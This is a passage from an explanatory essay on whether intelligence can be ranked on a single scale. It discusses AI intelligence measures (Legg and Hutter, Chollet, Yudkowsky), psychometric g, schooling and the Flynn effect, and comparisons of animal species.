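For example, suppose all eight sequences of three bits are equally likely and we have seen 0, 0. The third bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a rule that continues the pattern is right half the time, and so is a rule that expects the pattern to break. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a version of this result for algorithms that learn to label examples. With ten possible labels, every algorithm has an average error rate of 90% on examples it has not seen, which is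 no better than guessing.

Some critics have concluded from the no-free-lunch theorems that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter answer that these theorems assume all environments are weighted equally, which their measure does not do. With unequal weights, one prediction rule can outperform another on average. For example, if the sequence 0, 0, 0 is three times as likely as 0, 0, 1, a rule that predicts 0 after 0, 0 is right 75% of the time, while a rule that predicts 1 is right 25% of the time.

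Equal weights also describe the real world poorly. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) notes that almost no bit strings of a given length have a description much shorter than themselves. At most one in 512 has a description at least ten bits shorter. Treating all strings as equally likely therefore means expecting almost pure noise, with hardly anything to learn.

This is a good answer to the claim that general intelligence is impossible, but it does not determine which unequal weights to use. Equal weights would give a complete ranking, with every learner tied. Any other ranking requires an assumption about which environments matter or are likely. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes Legg and Hutter's attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for their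 formula. Someone who takes that view would not accept the scores even if everyone agreed on a reference machine.

### Optimisation power and skill acquisition

Two other proposals measure something narrower. In the 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested measuring how small a target a system hits. We rank the possible outcomes by how well they meet the system's goal, then find the fraction that are at least as good as the one it achieved. The optimisation power, in bits, is the number of times we have to halve 1 to reach that fraction. If a system reaches the eighth-best of 1,024 outcomes, the fraction is 8/1,024, or 1/128, and the power is 7 bits. Reaching the single best outcome takes 10 bits.

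This measure needs a ranking of outcomes and a way to count them, but no numerical rewards. Suppose a thief opens a lock with 1,024 combinations, one of which works. If each combination is an outcome, opening the lock takes 10 bits. If the only outcomes are "open" and "shut", and we count them equally, it takes 1 bit. The number also describes success at one goal, so comparing a chess player with a composer requires a further rule. Yudkowsky described intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, and did not equate it with optimisation power.

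François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Chollet argues that skill alone is a poor guide because a developer can produce it with built-in knowledge or vast amounts of practice. On his measure, a system scores higher for mastering tasks that differ from those it has already met, and lower the more relevant knowledge and experience it needed to do so. The score is relative to a chosen range of tasks. Chollet recommends using tasks that people can do and comparing systems that start with similar basic knowledge.

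The proposals disagree about which changes make a system more intelligent:

| Change | Universal intelligence | Optimisation power | Chollet's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| It plays chess better after more practice | Rises slightly, if we treat the trained system as a new agent and it loses nothing elsewhere | Rises, if the goal is to win | Does not rise |
| It reaches the same skill with less practice | Rises, if it earns more reward while learning | Stays the same, if we judge only the final result | Rises |
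| It behaves identically but uses less computing | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |

Legg and Hutter defend the last result for their own measure. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than the human just for having a smaller brain. Yudkowsky's emphasis on efficiency suggests that the rat would be more intelligent. Someone who says that a program "became more intelligent" could therefore be right on one of these accounts and wrong on another, even with complete information about the program.

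### Are real numbers the right kind of number?

Legg and Hutter complained that people who thought their work was obviously wrong could never explain why. Samuel Alexander suggests a possible reason, that intelligence may not fit the real numbers, the ordinary numbers on a continuous line.

If we keep adding the same positive amount to a real number, we eventually pass any other real number. This is the Archimedean property. Samuel Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, describes a case in which intelligence might lack it. A master agent spends eternity designing other agents, each significantly more intelligent than the last but all less intelligent than the master. If every significant improvement adds at least 1 point, the designed agents' scores must eventually pass the master's, which contradicts the assumption that they are all less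 intelligent than it.

We could instead give the designed agents scores of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and the master a score of 1. This keeps the order, but the gaps shrink towards zero although every improvement was significant. Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, accepts that real numbers can preserve the order but argues that the shrinking gaps would be misleading. He is objecting to using real numbers for the size of improvements, so his argument doesn't affect the comparative definition, which needs only an order. Real numbers can reproduce any complete ranking of possible computer programs, because there are no more such programs than whole numbers. Alexander's argument also requires an infinite series of agents, which no actual history of AI will contain.

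Alexander's main alternative is to use computable ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω × 2. The designed agents could have levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the master could have level ω, which is above them all even though the gaps between their levels don't shrink. To assign levels, Alexander imagines an agent that only proves theorems in an empty room. Its level depends on how far up the ordinals it can go using notations it knows are correct. To go further, the agent must spot a pattern in the earlier notations and find a way beyond it, which Alexander regards as a sign of intelligence. He grants that intelligence is probably not completely ordered, but compares his levels to IQ scores, which rank people anyway.

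Alexander (2019) also tried to compare agents without numbers. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* treats environments as voters, each of which votes for the agent that earns more reward in it. Arrow's theorem assumes finitely many voters, but when there are infinitely many, reasonable voting rules without a dictator exist. These rules specify which groups of environments are large enough to win, and the resulting comparison is complete and transitive. Mathematicians can prove that such rules exist, but nobody can write down a specific one, so we can't use them to find out which of two real systems is more intelligent.

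In *The Archimedean trap*, Alexander considers using other kinds of numbers for the rewards themselves. Formal Laurent series include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities and are fairly easy to work with, but he thinks they are still too limited. The hyperreal numbers are richer but depend on the same objects that nobody can write down. He thinks the surreal numbers, which include both systems, are the most promising, but he hesitates to call them practical.

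Even when intelligence is measured with real numbers, rescaling can make the same progress look slow or explosive. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) considers chess programs that approach perfect play and finds a scale that ends at perfect play more plausible than one that grows without limit. He is less sure about universal intelligence, because a tiny advantage in score might decide who survives in a society of agents close to the maximum.

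### A continuum without measurements

In current work on superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, use the score more cautiously and call this use "not literal". They take the score as a formal reason to think of intelligence as a continuum with AIXI at the upper end, but they do not calculate where humans or current AI systems would fall on it. They define AGI and ASI informally and assume a significant difference in score between the two.

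They also address the worry that "all computable tasks" is too broad. One could give more weight to tasks of present or future human interest, or keep only those tasks, though strictly excluding the rest would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees about AIXI. They acknowledge that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice, and suggest training systems on as much data from interesting sources as possible as a remedy. This may produce more useful systems, but people still have to decide which sources are interesting.

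Genewein and colleagues expect the score to rise smoothly with computing power if the algorithms are ideal. They acknowledge that real systems may have "jagged" abilities compared with humans and may improve unevenly. A series of ideal algorithms can score steadily higher on any fixed reference machine, but two real systems with different strengths are more like X and Y, whose ranking depended on the choice of reference machine.

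## Do people become more intelligent?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. This could make people easier to rank than Legg and Hutter's agents, whose abilities on different tasks may be unrelated. If human abilities correlate strongly enough, one number might summarise them without anyone having to choose a reference machine. We could then check whether that number rises as a child grows up, as schooling lengthens or from one generation to the next. Psychologists' candidate for this number is called the general factor, or g.

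### How psychologists extract the general factor

Charles Spearman proposed g in the early 1900s to explain why pupils' grades in different subjects were correlated. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no tendency to rise or fall together. Factor analysis, which grew out of Spearman's work, is a method for finding a small number of "factors" that would reproduce the correlations between many tests.

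In the simplest case there is one factor, g, and each test has a "loading", which is its correlation with g. If nothing else links the tests, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings. Suppose vocabulary correlates 0.56 with arithmetic and 0.48 with puzzles, while arithmetic and puzzles correlate 0.42. Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for puzzles fit exactly, because 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. We can then estimate each person's g as a weighted sum of their scores, with more weight on tests with higher loadings.

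Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variance (a measure of how widely people's scores spread) that the factor accounts for. Here the shares are 64%, 49% and 36%, or about half on average. For real intelligence tests, *g, a Statistical Myth* (Shalizi, 2007) puts the share between a quarter and two-thirds, and typically around a third. So g usually accounts for less than half of the variation in test scores.

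Real correlations don't fit a single factor this neatly either. Spearman's original theory had no shared factor besides g, and results from larger sets of tests refuted it. Later psychologists added factors for groups of related tests, such as verbal ones, and kept g as the leading factor or the top of a hierarchy.

### Four explanations of the same correlations

Spearman thought that everyone has some amount of a single general ability and uses it in every subject. In 1914 Godfrey Thomson showed that similar correlations could arise without one. If each test draws on a random part of a large pool of small, independent and equally important abilities, two tests correlate because they happen to use some of the same abilities. If one test draws on 64% of the pool and another on 49%, their correlation is about the square root of 0.64 × 0.49, which is 0.56. If a third test draws on 36%, its correlations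 with the first two are about 0.48 and 0.42. These are the same correlations as in the example above, but here no general ability produces them.

Shalizi simulated a version of this with 1,000 imaginary people, 11 tests and 2,766 independent abilities. In one run, a single factor explained 48% of the variance, and a standard statistical check showed no need for a second. The average over a thousand runs was 29%. Shalizi does not offer this as a realistic model of the mind. If anything, it produces g too easily, since the same check shows that one factor is not enough for real intelligence tests.

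Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed "mutualism", in which abilities start out unrelated but help each other grow. A child with a good memory learns words faster, a larger vocabulary makes reading easier, and through reading the child learns facts that help with other subjects. By adulthood the child's abilities have strengthened each other, so test scores correlate without a common cause.

Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory is closer to Thomson's, but it gives some processes a special role. Nearly every test requires people to control their attention and hold information in mind, while only a few require them to mentally rotate shapes. Poor attention can therefore lower someone's score on almost any test, however good their other processes are. This fits Shalizi's remark that if g correlates with anything in cognitive psychology, it is working memory capacity.

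On Spearman's account, a single ability would have to improve for g to rise. On the other accounts, someone could score higher on g because several separate processes had improved, and two people could get the same increase from improvements in different processes.

### Is g a myth?

Shalizi's main complaint is that people treat g as evidence of a single cause, when any set of positively correlated tests must produce a leading factor on which every test has a positive loading. When he generated random positive correlations between five imaginary tests a thousand times, the leading factor still accounted for 47% of the variance on average. He also thinks test design is circular, because psychologists accept a new intelligence test only if it correlates well with the old ones.

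The blogger Dalliard replies in *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* that Shalizi misstates several facts and leaves out the best evidence for g. One example, from a passage quoted in *Intelligence Tests* (2013), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, is the revised Woodcock-Johnson test. Its designers regarded g as a statistical artefact, so they did not want to produce a general factor, but the test has one. This is a good answer to the charge of circularity, but it does not rule out Thomson's explanation, because tests can share mental processes whatever their designers believe.

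Another reply draws on Scott Alexander's comparison of intelligence with strength, since neither word has to refer to something with a single cause. On Astral Codex Ten, he reports a correlation of 0.72 between scores on the verbal and mathematical halves of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, which is almost as high as the 0.76 between the grip strength of people's two hands.

This reply works well for comparing people, and Shalizi could accept much of it. He accepts factors as summaries of data and grants that IQ scores can help predict outcomes such as college grades and salaries. But a summary of how people differ need not describe how any one of them changes. Shalizi teaches factor analysis with data on cars, where the leading factor is roughly size, since bigger cars tend to be heavier, more powerful and more expensive. As a single car ages, however, its price falls while its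 length stays the same. We couldn't learn this from the factor, because it describes differences between models. Similarly, even if g is an excellent summary of the differences between people of the same age, it could be a poor guide to how they change over the next thirty years.

### Why an IQ can't record a child's growth

An IQ score compares a person with others of the same age. Test publishers give the test to a large sample from each age group and set the average for every group at 100, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. A score of 115 therefore means someone did better than about 84% of people their age.

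A girl with an IQ of 115 at seven and again at twelve has kept her place among her peers, all of whom have learned a great deal since. If her IQ falls to 110, she has almost certainly still improved, but by less than her peers did. IQ cannot be used to show that the average child becomes more intelligent, because the average child scores 100 at every age.

Other scores can show it, the simplest being the number of questions a child gets right when they retake the same test. Another option is to score every age group against the same people. *Cognitive Aging Revisited*, a study of a widely used adult test called the WAIS-5, scores adults of all ages on the norms for 25- to 34-year-olds. Statistical models can also place people of different ages on one scale. *Longitudinal Modeling of Age-Dependent Latent Traits* does this for working memory, memory for events and executive function, which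 includes planning and self-control. All three rise steeply in childhood. Because children normally get better at nearly everything at once, we can say that they become more intelligent without weighing one ability against another.

### Does school make people more intelligent?

Children get older and go to school at the same time, and only their schooling is easy to change. People with more education have higher IQs, but children with higher IQs also stay in education longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined studies that used three methods to separate the effect of education on IQ from the effect of IQ on education. The studies covered 42 datasets and 615,812 people.

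| Method | What it compares | People | Average age at final test | IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling for an earlier score | People with similar early scores but different amounts of later education | 51,645 | 63 | 1.2 |
| Changes in the law | People affected and unaffected by a rise in compulsory schooling | 456,963 | 48 | 2.1 |
| School-entry cutoffs | Children of almost the same age in different school years | 107,204 | 10 | 5.2 |

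Norway's school reform is a good example of the second method. Between 1955 and 1972 the government raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, and different areas made the change at different times. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes a study of more than 100,000 Norwegian men who were tested at 19, when they entered military service. The researchers estimated a gain of 3.7 points for each extra year of school. Because the timing of the change was close to random, cleverer boys choosing to stay in school longer is unlikely to explain the gain.

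The first method is weaker, as *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* argues. Suppose two twelve-year-olds both score 110, but one usually scores 115 and had a bad day, while the other usually scores 105 and got lucky. The first is more likely to go to university and score higher later, even if university has no effect on intelligence. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob acknowledge that an early test only partly corrects for earlier ability, so some of the 1.2 points may not come from education.

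The third method gives the largest effect, partly because many of its tests covered school subjects. The gain was 6.2 points on tests of reading, arithmetic, science and the like, and 3.8 on other tests. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no studies that checked whether these gains last into adulthood, and they don't know whether the effects of successive years add up. At 2.1 points a year, ten years of school would add 21 points, but each extra year might well add less than the one before.

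Schooling therefore probably raises test scores, though by an uncertain amount. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not tell whether it also raises g, because most of the studies they collected looked at specific tests. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* tested this directly in 1,091 people who took an intelligence test at 11 and a range of tests at about 70. The results fitted best with education improving particular skills without raising g. This is only one sample of older people, but it shows how someone could gain several IQ points from school without any change in their general factor score.

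### Is each generation more intelligent than the last?

Average scores rose through most of the twentieth century, a pattern known as the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. IQs don't show this rise either, because publishers reset the average to 100 with every new edition of a test. But it becomes visible when the same people score lower on a new edition than on an old one, or when a later generation scores higher than an earlier generation on the same edition.

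*To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) used both approaches with 1,187 twins from around Louisville, Kentucky, who were tested between 1957 and 1999 at ages 7 to 15. Scores rose by about three points a decade. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish conscripts, cites two large meta-analyses that found the same average gain, one of them by Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that the gains were about twice as large for "fluid" abilities, such as solving unfamiliar puzzles, as for "crystallised" ones, such as vocabulary.

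A gain of three points a decade adds up to 30 points in a century, so a person who was average at the start would score 70 on the norms from the end. Doctors often use 70 as a cutoff when diagnosing intellectual disability, and it is hard to believe that half of our great-grandparents were intellectually disabled. Either IQ points do not mean the same thing across a century, or most of the gain was in something narrower than intelligence.

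The rise has also stopped or reversed in some places. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) uses military conscription scores from Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991. Scores rose and then fell, with the decline starting among men born after 1975 (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2019, *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*). The same rise and fall appears among brothers with the same parents. This rules out the explanation that scores fell because parents with lower IQs were having more children, since that would change which families the men came from but not the differences between brothers.

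Results from other countries are mixed. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites a review that found falling scores in seven European countries and an analysis that found them in 13 countries across Africa, Europe and the Americas. In Austria, however, scores rose between 2005 and 2018.

#### Is the change in g?

Higher test scores show that a generation has become more intelligent only if the tests measure the same thing in both generations. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. It requires that people with the same underlying ability have the same expected score on each part of the test, whichever generation they belong to. A generation that grew up with puzzle books might do better on puzzles than equally able people from an earlier generation, and the puzzles would then exaggerate the change in ability.

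Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, checked five tests, including a Dutch version of the adult Wechsler test with results from 1967 and 1999. Measurement invariance failed. Some, but not all, parts of the tests were biased between generations, so an increase in the underlying abilities could not account for all the gains.

Scores from Norway's army are particularly easy to compare over time because it has used the same test every year since 1954. The test covers figure puzzles, word similarities and mathematical reasoning. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, found that the rise in scores up to 1993 came mostly from the figure puzzles, and the later fall mainly from words and mathematics. They attribute neither change to g. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military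 Training in the Nordic Countries* reports one explanation for the fall from earlier research, which is that young men now rely on digital tools for calculations and that the vocabulary test is out of date. If so, the lower scores may not mean that conscripts have become less intelligent.

Not every decline has such a harmless explanation. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* reports falling scores among German secondary school students on a figure-reasoning task that passed the check for measurement invariance. This kind of ability had usually risen the most in the past. But this was a single task, so the result doesn't show whether g fell.

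In Louisville, Giangrande and colleagues estimated that the general factor, g, rose by about three points a decade. Eight of the test's 11 parts did not rise in proportion to their loadings on g. Scores on puzzles and other non-verbal tasks tended to rise by more than their loadings would predict, and scores on several verbal tasks by less. Some researchers call such gains "hollow". Giangrande and colleagues reject the label because, they argue, g is a statistical summary and "not intelligence per se". They point out that nobody dismisses the harm from a brain injury just because it affects some abilities more than its effect on g would predict.

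They are right that a real improvement need not follow the pattern of g. But this defence makes it harder to use g as the single scale for measuring gains across generations, and without g we must again choose how much weight to give each ability whenever one rises while another falls.

Correlations between abilities can change as well. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that correlations between tests in Austria weakened while scores rose. A single number therefore summarised Austrians' abilities less well than before. This doesn't mean that the average Austrian had less general ability. Giangrande and colleagues warn that the strength of the correlations does not translate directly into the average level of g.

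### One person at 25 and 60

As with generations, an individual adult's abilities do not all rise or fall together. *When does cognitive functioning peak?* (Hartshorne and Germine, 2015) compared online test results from 48,537 people with norms from standard IQ and memory tests. Some abilities peaked around the end of high school, others levelled off in early adulthood and began to fall in people's thirties, and some did not peak until their forties or later. The British Psychological Society quotes Hartshorne as saying there is "probably not one age at which you're peak on most things".

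These comparisons are between people of different ages, so they can mix up ageing with the Flynn effect. People aged 60 were born 35 years before people aged 25, so at three points a decade they might score about ten points lower even if nobody's abilities changed with age. The ages at which abilities peak are not fixed, since vocabulary peaked about 15 years later in the online data than in norms from about 20 years earlier.

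Following the same people over time avoids some of this confusion. *Timing of cognitive decline onset and life-course trajectories* combines three long-running studies with 14,389 adults in total. On average, attention, language and several other abilities began to decline in the early thirties, while memory did not clearly decline until after 50. Individuals varied widely.

A woman who is average for her age at both 25 and 60 has an IQ of 100 both times, but her scores change if they are based on the norms for young adults. In *Cognitive Aging Revisited*, processing speed falls steadily from the early twenties, while verbal comprehension peaks between 45 and 54 and then stays fairly stable into the early seventies. On the young-adult norms, she might score 100 for speed, reasoning and knowledge at 25, and 85, 90 and 110 at 60. These numbers are invented, but the directions of change are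 realistic. Her average falls from 100 to 95 if all three abilities count equally, but rises to 101 if knowledge counts for 60% and the other two for 20% each.

A test's loading on g reflects how strongly it correlates with the other tests among people who took them at about the same time. Weights based on these loadings would come from data, but they wouldn't reflect how much a 60-year-old would benefit from ten more points of knowledge or miss the speed she had at 25. Among 60-year-olds, those who know the most may well also be the fastest, even though nearly all of them know more and work more slowly than they used to.

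Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski weighted traits by how much each matters for success in life. In *Worried about turning 60?*, Gignac (2025) explains that they combined 16 traits and found that overall functioning peaks between 55 and 60. Their data is limited, according to PsyPost's *When do humans reach their psychological peak?*, because it mostly compares different people of different ages, most of whom live in Western countries. The traits also go well beyond intelligence to include agreeableness, emotional stability and conscientiousness, which peaks at around 65. Someone could therefore score higher by becoming more careful and better-tempered without getting any better at solving problems.

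The journal paper *Humans peak in midlife* compares two sets of weights. One emphasises intelligence and core personality traits, and the other spreads the weight over more traits, such as moral reasoning and financial literacy. Both put the peak between 55 and 60, but older adults score well below young adults with the first set and about the same as them with the second. More extreme weights would move the peak too. Without misreading the data, someone could put it in the early twenties by counting only processing speed, or at around 50 by counting only verbal comprehension.

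## Do biological species become more intelligent?

A goldfish and a monkey usually can't take the same test, unlike a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old. People who compare species also often confuse two claims. The first is that a lineage, a line of ancestors and descendants, became more intelligent over time, as ours presumably did after it split from the chimpanzees' at least six million years ago. The second is that living species can be ranked from less to more intelligent, perhaps with fish at the bottom, then rats, monkeys and people.

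Whether lineages tend to become more intelligent is a separate question from whether species can be ranked by intelligence. Our ancestors could have improved at everything even if there is no answer to whether a crow is more intelligent than a dog. We might also be able to rank every living species even if lineages had no tendency to improve.

### The ladder of nature

The idea of ranking living things goes back to Aristotle and the *scala naturae*, or ladder of nature. In 1969 the psychologists William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell accused researchers on animal learning of still relying on it. *The comparative psychology of intelligence* (Macphail, 1987) describes one of their main targets, M. E. Bitterman, who had compared goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys on learning problems, sorted their behaviour into "ratlike" and "fishlike", and written of what happens "as we ascend the phyletic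 scale".

Hodos and Campbell objected that evolution produces a tree, with every living species at the tip of a branch. Rats do not descend from goldfish, so a difference between the two is not a step in the evolution of intelligence. The psychologist Russ Dewey (2007) explains that putting rat, cat, monkey and human in a line suggests that a slightly smarter rat would think like a cat, but each species thinks in its own way.

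This rules out treating living animals as stages in our own history, but we may still be able to rank them. Whales, horses and mice are all at the tips of branches, and we can rank them by weight. A ranking needs a property that all the species have in some amount, and we can't learn from a family tree whether intelligence is such a property. Macphail accepts that if one species can solve a wider range of problems than another, we can reasonably call it more intelligent. He adds that the two may have evolved their abilities along different paths, in which case we can learn little about the more able species' ancestors from the less able species.

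Macphail doubted, though, that anyone had found such a difference between two non-human vertebrates. After reviewing the experiments, he proposed assuming that these animals do not differ in intellect at all until someone shows otherwise. He thought humans were more intelligent because only we have an inborn capacity to acquire language.

He argues that an animal can fail a test for many reasons. It may not be hungry enough, may not see the objects well, or may have wings when the task requires hands, and no experimenter can make a fish exactly as hungry as a rat. In a 1942 experiment, rats that had been running for 256 food pellets suddenly received only 16. They then ran more slowly than rats that had never received more than 16. Goldfish whose reward dropped from 40 worms to 4 did not slow down, and Bitterman concluded that fish cannot form expectations. But rats don't always slow down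 either, for example when they run for sugar water and the experimenter makes it weaker. Bitterman later found that goldfish can learn the kind of association he had thought they couldn't.

These reversals are a good reason to distrust any single failure, but a weaker reason to believe that all the species are equally intelligent, particularly as Macphail paid little attention to research on animal problem-solving, most of which tested only one species at a time. Later reviewers have mostly moved away from his view. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species*, agree that the intelligence of non-human vertebrates does not differ in kind, but think that it differs in degree. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020) argues from research on birds that intelligence does vary between species.

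### Evidence for a common scale among primates

One way around Macphail's problem is to test whether the same animals do better at many unrelated tasks, since poor eyesight or a lack of hunger is unlikely to explain all the results. *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others* (Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson, 2006) combined results from 30 test procedures of nine kinds, including tool use, reaching around obstacles and remembering where food was hidden. The tests covered 24 primate genera (groups of closely related species). The paper's model gave each genus one number for general ability, and a fuller version added an adjustment for any kind of task at which the genus was unusually good or bad.

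The single numbers correctly predicted 194 of 229 comparisons between pairs of genera (85%), as many as the fuller model. Great apes performed significantly better than every other group, which is hard to reconcile with Macphail's view.

The data are thinner than the 85% suggests. Deaner and colleagues tested the numbers against the same comparisons they had fitted them to, so some agreement was inevitable. In one memory procedure, the results for orangutans, chimpanzees and gorillas came from one animal each. Macaques beat all three in one learning procedure. When two genera did better on different types of problem and their scores could not sensibly be combined, Deaner and colleagues generally recorded a tie. But two systems with different strengths may be impossible to rank, which is different from being equal. Deaner and colleagues call the notion of a one-dimensional ranking "flawed"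 and claim only that some primates have an advantage across a wide variety of tasks.

Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, found a similar pattern in reports of primate behaviour outside such tests. They searched more than 4,000 articles for examples of innovation, tool use, learning from others and extracting hidden food, added published reports of deception, and corrected for the amount of research on each species. Across 62 species, the five measures correlated between 0.51 and 0.74, and a single component accounted for 65% of the variation. Species' scores on that component also explained 36% of the variation in the laboratory test scores that Deaner and colleagues had compiled.

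Even so, the scores don't rise steadily with how closely a group is related to humans. Apes scored highest on average, but Old World monkeys, New World monkeys and prosimians (lemurs, lorises and their relatives) did not differ significantly from one another. The ability to score highly evolved separately at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes.

Counting reports is also an imperfect way to measure ability. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates* reports that *Pan* (chimpanzees and bonobos), orangutans and capuchins account for 96% of recorded primate tool use. A few famous tool users could therefore strongly influence the result, although Reader and colleagues found much the same pattern without the great apes. They also allowed one report to count both as social learning and as something else, such as tool use. They argue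 that the animal that invents a technique is not the one that copies it, but this double counting may have raised some of the correlations.

### Brain size as a proxy

Brain size is a scalar that we can measure in living animals and estimate from fossil skulls. If it tracked intelligence closely, it would give us a common scale for nearly all vertebrates.

In 2007 Deaner and three colleagues tested how well eight measures of brain size predicted the general-ability numbers from the earlier study. The sizes of the whole brain and of the neocortex, its outer layer, predicted them well. Measures that corrected for body size did not, according to *Bigger Is Smarter!*, a Grand Valley State University press release about the study. This was surprising because researchers had generally assumed that large animals need large brains just to run their bodies. Deaner warned against dropping the correction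 entirely, since elephants and whales have bigger brains than we do and he found it hard to imagine that they are smarter.

How species rank depends on how large a correction is made for body size. The usual correction, the encephalisation quotient (EQ), divides an animal's brain size by the size expected for its body, often assuming that the expected size grows with the two-thirds power of body weight. A gorilla weighs roughly 40 times as much as a capuchin monkey and has a brain roughly seven times as heavy. The two-thirds rule predicts a brain 11.7 times as heavy, so the capuchin has the higher EQ. *A farewell to EQ* instead estimates the power at about 0.27, by comparing males and females in primate species where the two differ greatly in size. The expected ratio is then only 2.7, which puts the gorilla well ahead. The paper reports that its measure fits the results of cognitive tests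 better than EQ does.

A single correction may not suit all mammals. In *Brain-body allometry revisited across mammals*, Hawks describes research by J. B. Smaers and colleagues, who found that brain size evolved very differently in different branches of the mammal tree.

In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues ran the largest direct test of the proxy, giving two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species. In the cylinder task, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube, then had to do the same with a transparent tube rather than reach straight for the food. In the "A-not-B" task, it repeatedly found food in one place, then watched someone move the food and had to search the new place. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success.

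MacLean and colleagues interpreted the tasks as tests of self-control. *The comparative science of "self-control"* objects that the results don't tell us how self-control evolved. The term usually means passing up a small reward now for a larger one later, and an animal could be good at holding back a movement without being able to wait for a better reward. The link with brain size may also hold for fewer species than it seemed. A 2025 reanalysis, *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, finds that monkeys and apes were the only group to clearly beat chance on the A-not-B task, and that the correlation with brain size was significant among them but not among other mammals.

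*Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these birds match great apes on the cylinder task, though a raven's brain weighs about 15 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400. Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, notes that brain size did predict performance when the researchers compared only birds. So brain size may be a reasonable guide among close relatives, but it can't put ravens and chimpanzees on one scale.

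### General factors within a species

The general factor in human test scores comes from comparing people with each other. Researchers have looked for a similar factor in animals by giving several tests to many members of one species. *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals* (Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of 0.185 across 555 correlations between animals' cognitive abilities, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. If every pair of tests had that correlation, each test would have a loading of 0.43 on a single factor, and the factor would account for 18.5% of the variance. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) puts the share in human tests at about half, and Shalizi's lower estimate is about a third.

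Results vary by species. Flaim and Blaisdell report a general factor in pigeons, but *A Modular Mind* reports that one factor was not enough to explain the differences between individual chimpanzees. Some of the weak correlations may be due to poor measurement. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* reports that pheasants' scores were mostly weakly related, even on similar tasks. A single task may therefore not measure an animal's ability well.

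A general factor is a feature of the population sample, as *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out, so finding one in two species does not give us a scale for comparing them. Mice and rats could both have a strong general factor while rats were better at mazes and mice at opening boxes. We can also sometimes rank species without a general factor. Suppose that skill at mazes has nothing to do with skill at opening boxes within either species, but every rat beats every mouse at both. Then neither species has a general factor, but rats are still better than mice at both tasks.

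### How the maximum can rise without a drive upwards

The first living things had no brains, and their descendants include humans. In *Full House* (1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that the maximum complexity of life would rise in this way even if evolution had no tendency to increase complexity. Life started close to the least complexity that a living thing can have, so it had far more room to become more complex than to become simpler.

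In a small example, eight lineages start at level 0, the lowest possible. At each step, half the lineages at each level move up one level and the other half move down one, or stay if they are at level 0.

| Step | Lineages at level 0 | At level 1 | At level 2 | At level 3 | Average level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
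| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The highest level and the average both rise at every step, although any lineage above 0 is as likely to fall as to rise. The biologist Daniel McShea calls this a passive trend. In a driven trend, lineages tend to increase wherever they are on the scale. McShea proposed ways to tell the two apart. If the trend is driven, the minimum usually rises too, and descendants exceed their ancestors more often than not, even far from the lower limit.

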